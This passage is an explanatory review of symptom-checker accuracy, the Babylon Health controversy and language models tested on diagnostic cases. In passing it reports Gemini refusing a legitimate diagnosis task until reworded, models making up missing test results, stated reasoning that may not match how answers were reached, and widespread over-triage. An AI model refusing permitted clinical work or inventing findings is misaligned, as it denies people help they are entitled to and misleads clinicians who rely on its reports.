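Researchers led from Harvard Medical School carried out the first large independent study. In *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015) tested 23 free checkers on 45 patient vignettes. A third described emergencies, such as a blood clot in the lung, a third described patients who needed a doctor less urgently, and a third described patients who could manage alone. According to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, two doctors independently decided the right level of care for each case and then settled their disagreements.

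| Measure | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 34% |
| Correct diagnosis in the top 20 | 58% |
| Triage, all vignettes | 57% |
| Triage, emergencies | 80% |
| Triage, doctor needed but not urgently | 55% |
| Triage, self-care enough | 33% |

Doctors did much better at diagnosis. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* summarises a later comparison on nearly the same vignettes, in which doctors put the correct disease first in 72% of cases. Razzaki and colleagues objected that this comparison did not properly test how well doctors or checkers gather information from a patient.

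However, most people who open a symptom checker are not choosing between it and a doctor, so comparisons with their other options are more useful. Semigran's team judged the checkers about as good as the telephone triage lines of doctors' practices and better than a general internet search, according to Medical Xpress' *How accurate are symptom checkers?* (2015). But the checkers did no better than people's own judgement. In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, 91 American adults without medical training triaged the same 45 vignettes and got 60.9% right on average, compared with 58% for the checkers.

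The maker of Isabel, which also had a version for patients, complained in a reply on the *BMJ*'s website that the audit had framed the subject wrongly, because such tools are meant to inform patients and help them ask their doctor the right questions. This is a fair defence of listing possible diseases, but it does not excuse poor triage, since a person told they can stay at home may not ask a doctor anything.

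Triage accuracy also varied widely between products in the 2015 data, from 33% for the worst checker to 78% for the best. The worst, iTriage, advised emergency care in every case, so it was right only for the 33% of vignettes that were emergencies. The 57% average is therefore a poor guide to any one app. The spread has not narrowed. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a review of 19 studies, reports accuracies from 11.5% to about 90%. The one checker tested in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* is near the top, with 91% on vignettes based on real patients who had previously been triaged wrongly.

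### Why makers lean towards over-triage

A symptom checker that sends a healthy person to hospital wastes their time, but one that tells a person having a heart attack to stay at home may kill them, and its maker may be held responsible. Babylon's model made this trade-off explicit by combining the probability of each disease with the harm it could do under each possible piece of advice. It recommended the advice that minimised expected harm, after adding a penalty for over-triage.

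For example, suppose the designers count staying at home with a heart attack as 1,000 units of harm and a needless ambulance as 10. The checker should then advise calling an ambulance whenever the probability of a heart attack exceeds about 1%, although 99 of every 100 people just above that threshold will not need one. If the designers count the missed heart attack as only 100 units, the threshold rises to about 9%. No medical study can supply these weights, so the designers must use their own judgement, and users never see the weights they choose.

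Overcautious advice mostly harms other people, because unneeded visits take appointments and emergency beds from patients who need them. The user also loses time and may have to pay. Middleton and colleagues listed excessive caution among the faults they wanted to avoid, since it leads to needless consultations. They also thought long lists of frightening diseases make people anxious, which is one reason babylon check gave only triage advice.

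The vignettes were split equally among emergencies, cases that needed a doctor and cases that people could manage alone, but real users are not. If 5% of users had an emergency, 25% needed a doctor and 70% could manage alone, the 2015 average triage accuracy of 57% would fall to about 41%, because the checkers did worst on people who could manage alone.

### Five years later

In 2020, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues in Berlin repeated the audit without industry funding, using 22 checkers and the same vignettes (*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, 2022). Only eight of the 15 checkers that had given triage advice in 2015 still existed. Median triage accuracy was 55.8%, compared with 59.1% in 2015. Among checkers that could recommend self-care, over-triage was almost three times as common as under-triage in 2015, but the two were nearly equal by 2020. These checkers recognised 79% of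 emergencies in the first audit and 57% in the second.

Applying the two sets of error rates to 1,000 users with the invented mix above shows what the change would mean in practice.

| Of 1,000 users | 2015 checkers | 2020 checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to emergency care | 246 | 82 |
| Sent there and needing it | 40 | 29 |
| Emergencies not sent there | 10 | 21 |
| Able to manage alone but told to seek care | 380 | 381 |

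The newer checkers would prevent 164 emergency department visits but miss 11 more emergencies. They would move needless care from hospitals to doctors' surgeries without reducing the total. Whether this is an improvement depends on the weights in the previous section.

None of the 22 checkers beat the typical layperson at both spotting emergencies and recognising when self-care is enough. Four, including Ada and the Mayo Clinic's, did better on emergencies, and five others did better on self-care. Checkers listed the correct diagnosis first in a median of 45.5% of vignettes, up from 35.5% in 2015, but the vignettes had been public for five years and developers may have tuned their products to them. Better diagnosis did not bring better triage, and even when a checker listed the right disease first, its triage advice was wrong 38% of the time.

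The two audits are not perfectly comparable, because one research assistant, who was not a native English speaker, entered all the cases in 2020, and the sample left out unpopular apps. But an Australian team that tested 36 checkers the same year found a similar pattern, with a median of 61.5% of emergencies recognised.

### Patients in an emergency department

Fraser, Cohan and colleagues (2022) used real patients instead of vignettes in *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*. They asked people at a Rhode Island emergency department to use Ada before seeing a doctor, and 40 of the 50 they approached finished. Three emergency physicians then worked from the same typed answers without meeting the patients.

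Ada's top five suggestions included at least one of the hospital's final diagnoses for 70% of the 30 patients whose diagnosis was clear. The physicians' rate was 69%, with three suggestions each. The similar rates suggest that the patients' typed answers, as well as the software, limited the result. The physicians fully agreed with Ada's triage in 62% of 37 cases and called it safe but too cautious in 24%. At least two of the three physicians considered the advice unsafe in five cases, or 14%.

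Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and the study left out the critically ill, for whom bad advice is most dangerous. The researchers worked at Brown University and local hospitals, but the lead researcher, Hamish Fraser, had earlier advised on a study that Ada's staff ran on symptom checkers.

### Babylon Health

Babylon, which Ali Parsa founded in London in 2013, sold video consultations and ran GP at Hand, a digital general practice within the NHS. In a 2016 test of its symptom checker, babylon check, actors played patients from 102 vignettes. IE CGC's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health* reports accuracy of 90.2% for the program and about 75% for doctors and nurses.

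In the summer of 2018 Babylon announced that its new system could diagnose as well as human doctors. Digital Health's *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018) reports that the company based the claim on questions like those in the qualifying examination for British general practitioners, on which its system scored 81%. In the paper by Razzaki and colleagues, most of whom worked for Babylon, the system had the right disease among its first three suggestions in 13 of 15 questions from one part of the examination and 27 of 36 from another. The simple average of those two scores is 81%. The examination requires candidates to do much more than list three diseases that include the right one, and the researchers acknowledged that their result did not amount to passing.

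The paper's main experiment was more informative. GPs, some of them Babylon employees, played patients from 100 vignettes. They consulted the chatbot and seven other GPs, each of whom saw 47 to 78 of the cases.

| | Babylon | Average of seven doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease on the list | 80.0% | 83.9% |
| Share of listed diseases that were correct | 44.4% | 43.6% |
| Triage at least as urgent as necessary | 97.0% | 93.1% |
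| Triage within the acceptable range | 90.0% | 90.5% |

An independent doctor who did not know the source of each list rated 83% of Babylon's lists as acceptable or better, within the range for the seven doctors. One of Babylon's own GPs accepted only 52%, well below the rate for any of the seven.

Within days, Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics, posted a critical review online, *Paper Review* (2018). He noted that the test used artificial patients and doubted whether a program that applies Bayes' theorem counts as AI. He then joined Hamish Fraser and David Wong in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*. According to Digital Health, they objected that doctors, not ordinary users, had entered the data. They concluded that the study gave no convincing evidence that the system could outperform doctors "in any realistic situation", and that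 it might do significantly worse.

The most damaging objection concerns who entered the data. A GP playing a patient knows that a question about chest pain also covers pressure in the chest, which a real patient might not. Razzaki and colleagues chose GPs over actors so that the answers would be accurate, which removed the most likely source of error. The study also had only 100 cases, so the margin of error around Babylon's 80% gives a range of about 72% to 88%. One doctor listed the correct disease in only 64% of cases, and without that doctor the human average would have been 87%. Babylon replied that this doctor was fully registered and saw real patients, that the study was a pilot, and that it had never claimed to beat doctors in natural settings. It promised a larger study with real patients.

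By then David Watkins, a cancer specialist at the Royal Marsden hospital in London, had been testing the chatbot for more than a year and posting videos on Twitter, under a pseudonym, that showed it missing red flags. In one case described by MedCity News, the app suggested an inflamed stomach or a sickle cell crisis for a fictitious 67-year-old smoker with pain in the centre of the chest. When a newspaper raised similar results in 2018, Babylon answered that the outcome could vary if the user selected a different symptom, according to Medical Brief. The software did work that way, but this was a flaw because a frightened user has no way to know which symptom to select.

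Watkins had also complained to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain. It replied in August 2019, but he felt that nobody was doing enough to protect patients. Pulse reports that he decided an anonymous critic would carry less weight, and in February 2020 he gave his name at a meeting in London and appeared on BBC television. Digital Health's *Babylon Health tries to rubbish noted Twitter critic as ‘troll’* (2020) records that Babylon called him a troll. The company also admitted to about 20 errors, which it had corrected.

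The chatbot was a Class 1 device, the lowest risk category, in which manufacturers certify their own products. *Row over Babylon’s chatbot shows lack of regulation* (2020), in the *BMJ*, used the dispute to argue that the rules were inadequate. The MHRA met Watkins that October and wrote to him in December. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Regulator reveals ‘concerns’ over Babylon’s ‘chatbot’*, two senior officials set out the agency's own concerns about the chatbot in the letter, and the agency was exploring how to address them. Lintern (2021) and others made this public in March 2021, about four years after Watkins's first warnings.

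The agency had little other evidence. The MHRA disclosed in its *Freedom of Information request on records of correspondence from doctors* that clinicians had sent it very few reports of incidents involving medical software, and that those it did receive were generally not about symptom checkers. Hospital staff can report a faulty pump because they see it fail, but a person wrongly reassured by an app is at home, and the doctor who eventually treats them may never hear about the app.

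Babylon's end had more to do with money. It listed in New York in 2021 at a valuation of about $4 billion but kept making losses. It gave up its last contract with an NHS hospital trust two years into a ten-year term, and Telehealth and Telecare Aware reports that the company saw the work as a distraction from the American market. In August 2023 two of its American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy, the British business went into administration, and another company, eMed, bought what remained of it. The collapse left open whether the chatbot was safe, because the only company with the records of millions of sessions no longer existed.

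### What users did with the advice

Most studies of symptom checker users record only what users say they will do. *Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients’ Plans* (Winn, Somai and colleagues, 2019), for example, examined the level of care that users of the chatbot Buoy intended to seek. After automated triage, 22.8% of members of a Portuguese health insurance plan changed what they intended to do. *User-Initiated Symptom Assessment With an Electronic Symptom Checker* cites a sample of nearly 500 users, three in four of whom followed the recommendation whatever its urgency.

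Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *From Advice to Action*, checked what people did as well as what they planned. They studied adults who used Ada through the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health network, between November 2023 and October 2024. Users recorded their plans before the assessment and again after reading Ada's report, and only then saw links for booking an appointment. The researchers looked for visits in CUF's records over the next 14 days and emailed people who had none. The German research ministry paid for the study with European Union money. Several of the researchers worked for Ada, including Cotte, who ran the statistical analysis. Others worked for CUF, whose statisticians audited the results.

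A third of the users changed their plans after reading the report, and the share who were unsure what to do fell from 12.6% to 5.0%. Their behaviour changed more than their plans, as only 41% of the 717 people whose plans and actions were both known did what they had first intended. Visits to specialists were less common than planned (30% against 50%), and visits to primary care were more common (42% against 16%). Emergency visits were also more common than planned (21% against 13%), although the paper's discussion refers to reduced emergency use.

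Three senior CUF doctors, who did not know what Ada had advised, then judged which level of care had been right for each patient outside the emergency department. By their standard, 29.8% of these users had planned appropriate care beforehand and 64.4% went on to get it. Little of this rise came from the diagnostic report. Just after reading it, and before seeing the booking links, only 35.3% of users had an appropriate plan, up from 30.0%. The rest came later, after the app had offered same-day appointments and video consultations and some illnesses had got better or worse. Cotte and colleagues could not see which links people had clicked and had no control group, so they describe the result as the effect of the whole package. A study that gave half the users the booking links without Ada's questions could separate the effect of the links from that of Ada's assessment.

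A randomised experiment gives better evidence that the advice can help. Laypeople who used a symptom checker raised their triage accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%, and recognised more emergencies without under-triaging more often. The setting was artificial, however, because participants were not deciding about their own care.

The users in Cotte's study were also an unusual group. Of the 33,746 people the app invited to take part, the researchers enrolled 1,470 and learned what 721 of them did. To be included, people had to share their report with a CUF doctor, which someone planning to stay at home has little reason to do. The panel could not judge the 50 people who looked after themselves at home, because there were no notes on them.

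Evidence on harm is even more limited. Of the 96 people who had planned to go to the emergency department, 37 chose less urgent care. The panel could assess 29 of them and thought 27 had been right not to go. In the other two cases, pneumonia and a suspected broken wrist, Ada had recommended emergency care and the patients went elsewhere. Of the 207 users who chose less urgent care than they had planned, five later needed observation in an emergency department. However, the researchers could count only what happened inside CUF, and many patients in Portugal who become seriously ill go to public hospitals because private hospital admission requires a large deposit.

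## Language models on written cases, 2022 to 2026

All the programs described so far, from Leeds to Ada, ran on material that people had prepared for diagnosis: a table of frequencies, a set of rules, a tree of questions or, in Isabel's case, a library of disease descriptions. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had none of these. It was a general program for producing text, and users soon found that it would answer a description of symptoms with a list of diseases. Researchers first tested such models on written cases, which a model can read without conversion.

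### How a language model produces a differential diagnosis

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, it predicts each token in an enormous collection of websites, books and articles from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. A model can predict the word after "pain that began near the navel and moved to the lower right suggests" only if its parameters capture the link with appendicitis. It acquires medical knowledge as a by-product of this training. Nobody estimates evoking strengths, and the finished model contains no table of diseases that a doctor could open and correct.

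Further training teaches a language model to answer questions instead of just continuing a text. To make a medical model called AMIE, Google's researchers trained a general model on 11,450 questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination, 218 conversations between clinicians and patients, and summaries of hospital records (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*).

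The model writes its answer one token at a time. Suppose someone types in a summary of Richard's illness and asks for a ranked list of diagnoses. After the number 1, the model might give, to use invented figures, a probability of 50% to "Aortic", 25% to "Acute" (the start of "Acute coronary syndrome", a term that covers heart attacks), 15% to "Myocardial" (the start of "Myocardial infarction", a heart attack) and 10% to everything else. The software usually picks a candidate at random, weighted by these probabilities. If it picks "Aortic", the next word will almost certainly be "dissection", and the model will then predict the second entry from text that includes both words.

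The same case can therefore produce different lists on different runs. The 50% is the chance of a word, not of a disease. In this example, two names for much the same problem together have 40%, so the choice of wording affects which disease comes first. The process does not multiply pre-test odds by likelihood ratios. If a user asks how likely a dissection is, the model writes a number the same way it writes a name.

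Language models can still give sensible probabilities. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o1-preview, with 553 doctors and other clinicians who had estimated the probability of disease before and after a test in five primary care cases. The clinicians' estimates varied far more than the models'. In a case of suspected heart disease, o1-preview came much closer than GPT-4 or the clinicians to the probability supported by published studies.

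OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company had trained it to write out long reasoning before answering, by rewarding reasoning that led to correct answers. In this reasoning, the model can check a disease against the findings and reconsider it if they conflict, whereas INTERNIST-1 could never withdraw a conclusion. The written reasoning may not accurately show how the model reached its answer.

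A model will also generate an answer when it lacks the facts. A pilot for the AMIE study suggested that doctors would ask for test results missing from the case and that the model would make them up, so the researchers warned participants not to ask for them. INTERNIST-1 did not have this problem because it prompted the user for missing information.

### One case in two kinds of program

DXplain, which scores diseases by points much as INTERNIST-1 did, is still in use and is a convenient comparison. Suppose a doctor wants a differential diagnosis for Richard from the following summary. A 54-year-old man had sudden, severe chest pain while lifting weights. The pain moved to his upper back and faded, and pressing on his chest does not hurt. A blood test for clotting activity is 13 times the upper limit of normal, and the blood pressures in his arms differ by 23 points.

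| | DXplain-style program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctor does | Searches a dictionary of about 6,100 terms and enters each finding separately | Pastes in the paragraph and asks for a list |
| Source of the medical knowledge | Curated profiles of about 2,680 diseases | Text that the company collected for training |
| What comes back | A ranked list of diseases that have profiles | A list of whatever length the doctor requests, usually with reasons, and answers to follow-up questions |
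| Support for each suggestion | The findings that count towards the disease, and others that would strengthen the case | A written justification, sometimes with references, which may contain errors or inventions |
| Same case entered again | The same list | Possibly a different list |
| How to correct a mistake | Change the profile | Train the model further or reword the request |

The language model is clearly less work to use, and it keeps details that the dictionary would discard. DXplain records test results only in relative terms such as high or normal, so a result 13 times the upper limit may count the same as one that is slightly raised. On the other hand, a DXplain user can see which findings went into the calculation, and its developers can look up the weight behind a wrong answer, which nobody can do with a language model. When DXplain failed to suggest aortic dissection for a patient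 who had had chest pain for three weeks, its developers traced the failure to a weight that counted too heavily against dissection when symptoms had lasted that long.

### Published cases and training-data contamination

Researchers first tested language models on difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*), the same series Miller and colleagues had used to test INTERNIST-1. In 2023 a team in Boston gave 70 of these cases to GPT-4, and its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one or something very close to it in 72.9% of them.

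McDuff's team at Google tested AMIE on 302 cases from the same series, published between 2013 and 2023. AMIE included the correct diagnosis in its first ten suggestions in 59.1% of cases and ranked it first in 29.2%. Twenty American internists, who each worked on some of the cases, scored 33.6% and 15.9% from the case alone, and about 44% and 24% when they could search the internet and medical references. The figures with search are the fairer comparison, since doctors look things up when a case is difficult. The doctors had the advantage of seeing the images and tables, while AMIE received only the text.

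The journal prints the answer along with each case, and the models' training text might include copies of the articles or discussions of them. A model trained on the answer may simply reproduce it, a problem researchers call contamination.

Google's team checked for overlap between the cases and the model's training text. On the 56 cases with no overlap, AMIE's top-ten accuracy was slightly lower than its overall figure, at 55.4%, and its top-one accuracy was higher than its overall figure, at 35.4%. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview on 143 cases from 2021 to 2024 and compared those published before the end of its training data with those published after. Its list included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But these percentages imply that there were only 34 later cases, too few to rule out a true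 drop of 20 points.

Neither check suggests that memorization accounts for most of the models' success, though neither rules out a modest boost from it. The checks also do not address the usual weakness of vignettes, which is that someone has already chosen the relevant facts.

### DXplain against GPT-4 and Gemini

Testing on unpublished cases avoids the risk that a language model memorized them during training. The Laboratory of Computer Science at Massachusetts General Hospital, which develops DXplain, had kept a set of 36 for more than 20 years, which Friedman and colleagues had used to test Iliad and QMR in 1999. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) entered these cases into DXplain, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5. They did not find the cases online and had never used them to build DXplain.

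DXplain could not process the case narratives as written, so the researchers had to convert them into the program's terms. Six hospital doctors with no connection to the program reviewed the narratives, three to a case, marking every finding and then the ones they considered relevant to the diagnosis. Two of the researchers, who did not know the correct diagnoses, kept each finding that at least two of the three doctors had marked and matched it to a DXplain term. The language models received the original text and were instructed to act as the discussant at a hospital conference and list at least 25 diagnoses from most to least likely. Halfway through, Gemini returned a message that it was only a language model and could not help, and the researchers had to reword the instruction.

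| Cases out of 36 with the correct diagnosis | DXplain, all findings | DXplain, relevant findings only | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With laboratory results: in the top 25 | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |
| With laboratory results: in the top five | 14 (39%) | 14 (39%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |
| Without laboratory results: in the top 25 | 20 (56%) | 18 (50%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
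| Without laboratory results: in the top five | 10 (28%) | 10 (28%) | 7 (19%) | 10 (28%) |

None of the differences between DXplain and the language models was statistically significant. With laboratory results included, DXplain led GPT-4 by three cases. That lead depended on entering every finding, as future software linked to the patient's record might do. Doctors now enter only the findings they think relevant, and when only those were entered, DXplain and GPT-4 tied at 23 cases.

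Mass General Brigham's press office was less cautious. It titled its release *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease*, although the text described DXplain as somewhat better and mentioned that the difference was not statistically significant. The headline also omitted that DXplain's own developers had run the test and that the language models dated from March 2024. Later models do better on this kind of task. On a set of 70 *NEJM* cases, GPT-4 listed the right diagnosis or a very close one 72.9% of the time, and o1-preview did so 88.6% of the time.

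The set-up helped DXplain in two other ways. Its knowledge base contained all 36 diagnoses, which a doctor with a new patient could not count on. Three doctors and two people who knew the program's vocabulary also worked on each case, doing far more than one busy user would. The doctors' markings show how much the choice of findings depends on the user. Of the findings that at least one doctor called relevant in a sample of the cases, all three agreed on only 20%, and half were marked by just one.

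With a language model, the doctor doesn't have to make this choice, at least when the case is already written down. GPT-4 also seems to do well compared with the doctors in the 1999 study. In a separate test that Feldman and colleagues cite, it included the correct diagnosis in its first six suggestions for 61% of the same 36 cases. The doctors and students in the 1999 study listed the correct diagnosis less than half the time, even after consulting a program. The scoring was not identical, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

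DXplain and the language models often missed different diagnoses. Counting every version of the cases that the researchers entered, DXplain missed nine, and at least one of the language models found six of these. DXplain found more than half of the diagnoses that either language model missed. Together, the three programs listed the right disease in 33 of 36 cases, though a doctor would have had to read up to 75 suggestions per case. DXplain overlooked some rare diseases because it favours common ones when the findings are vague. It missed another diagnosis because its profile of the disease lacked an abnormal protein that the patient had. It also missed a case of bleeding around the brain because the case summary stated that a scan had shown no such bleeding.

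Feldman and colleagues suggest using a language model to extract findings from a patient's notes and DXplain to rank the diagnoses. In their early trials, a language model could extract the findings reliably. Combining the two would remove the slow data entry that had held DXplain back, and doctors could still check the calculation.

### Rare genetic diseases

The strongest result for an older method comes from genetics. Exomiser, a program whose users include Britain's Genomic Medicine Service, ranks inherited diseases, normally by combining a patient's symptoms with their genome. It takes symptoms as terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a controlled vocabulary for the features of genetic diseases. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, 2026) compared Exomiser with seven language models on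 5,213 patients with 378 different diseases, drawn from 726 publications. They ran Exomiser without genetic data to keep the comparison even.

| Correct disease | Exomiser | Best language model (o1-preview) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 35.5% | 23.6% |
| In the top three | 46.3% | 31.2% |
| In the top ten | 58.5% | 36.8% |

With so many patients, chance cannot explain the gap. Exomiser also did better for patients with heart, nerve or immune problems, and whether patients had few or many recorded features. Three models trained specially on medical text did worse than the general ones. The best of the three ranked the correct disease first in 19% of cases.

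Reese and colleagues also addressed a weakness of earlier tests, the inconsistent judgement of whether an answer was close enough to the correct diagnosis. In one *NEJM* case, the patient had a heart attack linked to pregnancy, probably from a tear in a heart artery. GPT-4 suggested two other heart complications of pregnancy, which a lenient marker might accept. In an earlier study, two doctors scoring GPT-4's answers to such cases gave the same score only 66% of the time. Reese's team instead used software to match each suggestion to a standard catalogue of diseases and apply the same rule to every program. The software could not match about 6% of the suggestions, so the language models may have been denied credit for a few correct answers.

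The format in which the language models received the cases matters more. The patients' records existed only as coded terms, 16 per patient on average, which is the normal input for Exomiser. For the language models, software turned these terms into a short text that gave the patient's sex and age and listed the features that were present and absent. Language models learn from sentences, but these received no account of how the illness had developed or what the doctor had found odd. The researchers could not test how much this hurt the models' performance, because many of the records came from tables in the original articles and no narrative existed.

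Results from other studies hint that the form and difficulty of the cases greatly affect performance. When another group wrote textbook-like descriptions of 63 genetic conditions, each with two to five characteristic features, language models ranked the right answer in their top ten 81% to 89% of the time. Those cases were much easier, so they do not show how well the models would have done with full notes on the 5,213 patients. A fair conclusion is that Exomiser is better when somebody has already coded the findings, as genetics clinics often do.

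The language models may have been trained on the published case reports. Exomiser may also have benefited from them, because its disease profiles come largely from the medical literature and may draw on some of the test patients. The Monarch Initiative, which develops Exomiser, also produced the software that generated the prompts and the disease catalogue used to score the answers.

Exomiser is much stronger with the genetic data it was designed to use. Among 4,877 patients whose diagnosis a genetic test had confirmed, it ranked the right gene first in 82.6%. Newer systems therefore try to give language models similar specialised help. RDguru combined an older OpenAI model with likelihood ratios and a search of reference material. It had the correct disease in its top ten in 69.3% of 238 cases, although its developers had trained it on the same cases. In DeepRare, from a Chinese group, a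 language model directs tools that search the literature, compare similar patients and analyse genetic data. Its developers reported higher accuracy than Exomiser. These results do not contradict the finding of Reese and colleagues, which concerned language models working alone, but they suggest that curated knowledge still helps even when a language model does the reasoning.

### Reasoning models against doctors

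In December 2024 Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, from Harvard, Stanford and other American centres, posted the first version of the o1-preview study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. *Science* published the final paper in April 2026 without "superhuman" in the title, but the results were much the same.

o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of the 143 *NEJM* cases and put it first in 52%. In 87.5% of the cases where it made sense to ask which test to order next, the model chose the one that the patient's doctors had used. Its widest margin over doctors was on five cases about treatment and next steps, where its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors who could use their normal references.

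The most important experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected patients who had come to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The full version of OpenAI's o1 and two senior doctors each wrote a differential diagnosis from the text of each record as it stood at three points in time. Two other doctors then scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. One guessed the source correctly 15% of the time and the other 3%, and otherwise they mostly said that they did not know.

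| Correct or very close diagnosis on the list | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival, at triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Nobody had tidied the notes or removed misleading details, which answers one of the main objections to written cases. The model's lead was widest on arrival, when the record contains the least information. A lead of 12 percentage points over the first doctor is about nine of the 76 patients.

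Some news reports overstated this result, including Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the paper in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, but objected to a press release that described the model as beating doctors at emergency room decisions. The task was to write a second opinion from the notes, after a nurse had already decided what to ask and write down. The two doctors could not question or look at the patient, and nobody used the lists to treat patients.

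Eighteen of the paper's teaching cases had a list of diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. From the first information available, o1-preview named a median of 92% of these diagnoses, which was not significantly better than GPT-4, senior doctors or trainees. With only 18 cases, though, a real difference would be easy to miss. But o1-preview did much better than the senior doctors on the quality of its written reasoning in the same set of cases, getting full marks on 78 of 80 answers compared with their 28 of 80.

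Six further cases came from an old study of diagnostic programs. The study's organisers had never released the cases, so no model could have memorised them. The median score was 97% for o1-preview, 92% for GPT-4 and 74% for doctors with their usual references. o1-preview's lead over doctors fell just short of statistical significance because there were so few cases.

### Ordering tests step by step

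In all of these experiments the model received its information in one piece or a few large ones, but doctors have to work out what to ask. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of that skill, which Microsoft researchers built from 304 *NEJM* cases. The doctor or program being tested first sees two or three sentences, for example that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and low blood oxygen, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

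A second language model, the gatekeeper, held the full case and released a finding only when the player asked for it specifically. At first it replied "not available" when the published case lacked a result, but players could infer from this that they were on the wrong track, so the researchers had it invent a plausible result instead. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as doubtful and concluded that none had given the diagnosis away. A third model scored the final answers, and the researchers priced the tests at one American health system's rates and added $300 per visit.

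Microsoft's own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), instructs a single language model to play five members of a panel. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and revises it after each finding. Another picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information, and a fifth checks for errors. The panel then decides whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis. Iliad had chosen its next test on a similar principle, but by calculating from stored probabilities rather than by debating the options in words.

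| Player | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 general doctors, without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, keeping to a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels together, with o3 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy comes from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that followed o1. The panel's three-point gain without a budget could be chance, but the panel more clearly reduced the number of tests o3 ordered. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become ill after drinking hand sanitiser. Used alone, o3 attributed his illness to an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, spent $3,431 and got the answer wrong. The panel raised the possibility early on that he had swallowed something on the ward, asked him about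 hand sanitiser, confirmed it with a blood test and spent $795.

A language model with access to the case file played that patient. It reported the hand sanitiser because the file mentioned it, whereas a real man in that position might deny it. The gatekeeper's answers were also in clinical language and free of memory errors. So the test measures how well a program chooses its questions when every question gets a true and clear reply.

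The doctors' 19.9% should be read with similar caution, because the researchers had forbidden them to search the internet, where the answers could be found. The doctors were also all generalists, who in practice would send such patients to specialists. The final version, which *Science* published in October 2026, partly addressed these limitations. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without, against 83% for MAI-DxO. The gap was smaller on a new set of more ordinary emergency department cases, where MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%. Neither version included specialist teams.

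The models' high scores are unlikely to come from having seen the cases in training. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 latest *NEJM* cases aside until the design was final. Most of these appeared after the models' training data ended, and the models did slightly better on them than on the rest. A more serious limit is that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint. Suspecting a rare disease in every patient therefore carried no penalty, and the study could not measure false alarms. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which real patients will answer MAI-DxO's questions and doctors will assess them independently.

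Another 2026 study had language models work through hospital records as agents, requesting information and tests themselves. Its results appear in the tables accompanying *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*. Of 311 emergency cases, the system diagnosed 87.8% correctly and doctors 78.1%. The system requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, and doctors 38.3%. But there were only eight possible diagnoses, and a program simulated the patients' side of the conversation from their discharge summaries.

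### Better at diagnosis than at triage

Language models have improved less evenly at triage, deciding how urgently someone needs care. *LLMs Near Physician Diagnosis but Lag in Triage* (2025) summarises a test of eight models, including GPT-4, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on 48 invented cases of fewer than 50 words each. The cases were split evenly between emergencies, people who needed a doctor within a day or within a week, and people who could look after themselves. The best models came close to the diagnostic accuracy that primary care doctors achieved on the same cases, but all the models did worse at triage. Most of their triage mistakes overstated the urgency, such as sending people to emergency care who could have waited for an appointment.

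The models did better at triage when given the other 47 cases with their answers. They under-triaged less and over-triaged more, so part of the gain came from shifting the balance between the two errors, as the makers of symptom checkers do. The worked examples came from the same set as the test, so the models may have learned the habits of the people who wrote the answers as much as any general skill.

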